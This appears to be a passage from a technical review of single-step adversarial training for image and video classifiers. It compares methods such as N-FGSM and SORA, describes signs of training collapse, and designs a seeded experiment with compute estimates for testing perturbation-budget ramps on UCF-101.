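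- ATAS adapts the step size to each image.
- MultiGrad perturbs only the values whose gradients have the same sign from three random starting points.
- N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the budget before taking its step.
- SORA, their own method, adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss.

Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10. The test budget appears to match the training budget in each column.

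| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

At 16/255, MultiGrad had 74.9% clean accuracy but no robustness, while N-FGSM had 61.2% clean and 29.2% robust accuracy, so choosing by clean accuracy would pick the wrong model. ATAS had even higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was low and had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

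SORA estimates the step that would reach the top of the bump in the loss:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}$$

Here g is the gradient before a trial step of length α, p is the sign of g, and g′ is the gradient after the step. In the example above, the slope starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.15 after a step of 2. The formula gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

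In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant and estimates the ratio from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes. It also draws a separate random step between zero and α* for each pixel value.

The stated budget of 16/255 doesn't cap the training perturbations of N-FGSM or SORA. N-FGSM can add noise of 32/255 and then a step of 16/255 without clipping the total to the budget, so a single value can move by 48/255. SORA's random start and largest allowed step can add up to the same amount. Their results don't show that a network trained strictly within 16/255 would do as well.

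### Watching for it on video

Single-step training doesn't always fail on video. In an ablation on UCF-101, Wang and colleagues trained a 3D ResNet-18 with plain single-step attacks and reached about 20% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. Standard PGD training reached 24.5%. VFAT-S, their fastest method, combines single-step attacks with augmentation. It reached 28.6% and trained in 24 minutes, less than a quarter of the time PGD training took.

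Success on one dataset doesn't mean the method will work on other footage. N-FGSM worked on CIFAR-10 but had almost no robustness on PathMNIST. Clean accuracy can also end up low. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues' plain single-step training ended with 16.0% clean accuracy and no accuracy under AutoAttack. That result could be mistaken for an ordinary training collapse, so it helps to also check accuracy under the single-step attack used in training.

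Pan defines the event as occurring when validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for three more, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays above 30%. Anyone can check a training log against this definition. Many video models never reach 30% robust accuracy, so the thresholds would have to be lower for them.

Weak multi-step attacks can't replace PGD-10 in this check. After the failure, Pan's network still had 86% accuracy under three steps of 2/255.

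An earlier warning sign takes almost no extra computation to check. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build the attack with the gradient at the attacked input, which training already computes to update the weights. The cosine similarity between the two began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

Pan tested an automatic repair that resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best. His own single-step method failed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The reset did not prevent plain single-step training from failing, because the running average eventually lost its robustness too. In one failed run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while test robustness vanished, so a final test with AutoAttack is still necessary.

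### Choosing a budget in order

The test budget should be chosen first, because it describes the attacker and shouldn't depend on how training turns out. *VCR-Bench* offers only one reference point, since its attacks with access to the network all use 8/255. It describes its settings as a specific operating point and says that stronger budgets might change the rankings.

The paper's main experiments use 100 videos from Kinetics-400. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to distinguish schedules that differ by a few points. The software can still be useful for a larger test, since it also supports UCF-101 and records the budget of every run.

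The next step is to tune the test attack on a model with ordinary training. Kinfu and Vidal's rule gives a starting step size of about a quarter of the budget. The evaluator can then add steps until accuracy stops falling, and use the same settings for every model. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean videos, as in Wang and colleagues' HMDB-51 results, suggests a mistake in the evaluation.

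Once the test is fixed, short training runs at a few small budgets can narrow the range of training budgets. Each run should log the adversarial training loss, clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at the fixed test budget. If the loss ends near the level of random guessing, it is worth trying a longer run and one with a lower learning rate before ruling out that budget.

The limit on the perturbation budget is the point at which clean and robust accuracy first both fall. Extra runs between the largest budget that works and the smallest that fails can locate it more closely, for example between 0.5/255 and 1/255 for surveillance video. Each budget near the limit needs runs with several random seeds, because some may succeed and others fail.

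If a fixed budget below the limit gives enough robustness against the chosen test attack, a schedule is unnecessary. Otherwise, a warm start is the easier option to try first, since it can reuse a model from the sweep, while a ramp needs a new run and more settings.

### An experiment to isolate the ramp

Neither published video ramp was run with all the controls needed to show what the ramp contributed. UCF-101 is a good dataset for running them, because Kinfu and Vidal's network trained successfully on it at a fixed 8/255 but failed at 12/255. The following design uses 20 epochs and a target of 12/255, with budgets listed in units of 1/255.

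| Training | Epochs 1–12 | Epochs 13–20 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ramp with a hold | 1, 2, 3, … 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Same budgets in random order | 1 to 12 in equal shares, shuffled across batches | 12 | 8.7 |
| Warm start | 8 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Fixed small budget | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Shuffling only the first 12 epochs keeps the final hold the same in the ramp and the random-order run. If the shuffle covered all 20 epochs, the random-order model would train on weaker attacks at the end, and those attacks, rather than the order of the early epochs, might explain its lower robustness.

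The learning rate should stay constant for the first 12 epochs and then fall on the same schedule in every run. This avoids the uncertainty in FrameShield's ramp, where the largest budgets may have coincided with a very low learning rate.

All runs should also use the same number of PGD steps and the same ratio of step size to budget. The warm start and the last control might need a smaller budget with the strongest attack, which made Kinfu and Vidal's 8/255 run do badly.

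If the ramp beats the fixed target but only matches the random order, it is enough to include small budgets early on, in any order. If the ramp also beats the random order, the order matters. If a warm start does as well as the ramp, the gradual rise is unnecessary.

Comparing the ramped runs with the fixed 8/255 runs shows whether the later training at 12/255 adds any protection. If the fixed runs are just as robust to attacks at 12/255, the ramp has avoided a collapse but has not made the model more robust than a smaller fixed budget would.

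Tests at perturbation budgets of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 (out of 255) would include the target and show whether gaining robustness there lowers accuracy under smaller attacks. Running AutoAttack on a random subset of clips would check for gradient masking. The main comparison should use the weights from the final epoch, because picking the best checkpoint could hide a late failure.

Five seeds per schedule would be a reasonable minimum. Suppose all five fixed-target runs collapse and all five ramped runs succeed. If the schedule made no difference, a complete split in either direction would have a probability of 2 in 252, or 0.8%. With three seeds per schedule, the probability would be 2 in 20, or 10%.

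A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. Pan notes that four runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. For five runs, the same calculation gives 45%.

Runs with matching seeds can still draw different random numbers. Pan found that adding measurements during training changed which seeds failed, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers. Separate random number generators for the data order, the attacks, the budget shuffle and the measurements would prevent this.

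### The cost of the experiment

One PGD-10 run takes 9,537 clips × 11 passes per clip × 20 epochs = 2,098,140 forward-backward passes. Five schedules with five seeds each would take about 52.5 million. The warm start and the fixed 8/255 run are identical for their first 12 epochs, so sharing those epochs would cut training from 100 epochs per seed to 88, and the total to 46.2 million passes.

Testing each model with a 50-step attack on all 3,783 test clips at four non-zero budgets takes 756,600 passes, or 18.9 million for 25 models. Training and testing together take about 65 million passes, not counting AutoAttack.

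The 440 epochs would take about 19 hours on a 3D ResNet-18 and 68 hours on Video Swin at Wang and colleagues' training speeds, if their PGD runs used ten steps and a training set of the same size. The larger ResNeXt-101 that Kinfu and Vidal used would probably take longer than the ResNet-18. A different network would need a new sweep first, since its limit may not lie between 8/255 and 12/255.

Running the fixed-target schedule first could avoid much of this computation. If training proceeds normally with every seed, the target is too small to test whether a ramp can prevent training from failing, and the researcher can raise it before running the other schedules. If compute is limited, the three most informative schedules are the fixed target, the ramp and the random order, which take 31.5 million training passes with five seeds.

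The same design would suit surveillance video, with 1/255 as the target and 0.5/255 as the small budget. But FrameShield's full pipeline takes about 30 hours, so 25 complete runs would need up to 750 hours, or about a month on the same two graphics cards. Reusing the first-stage model and its pseudo-labels would shorten the total time.
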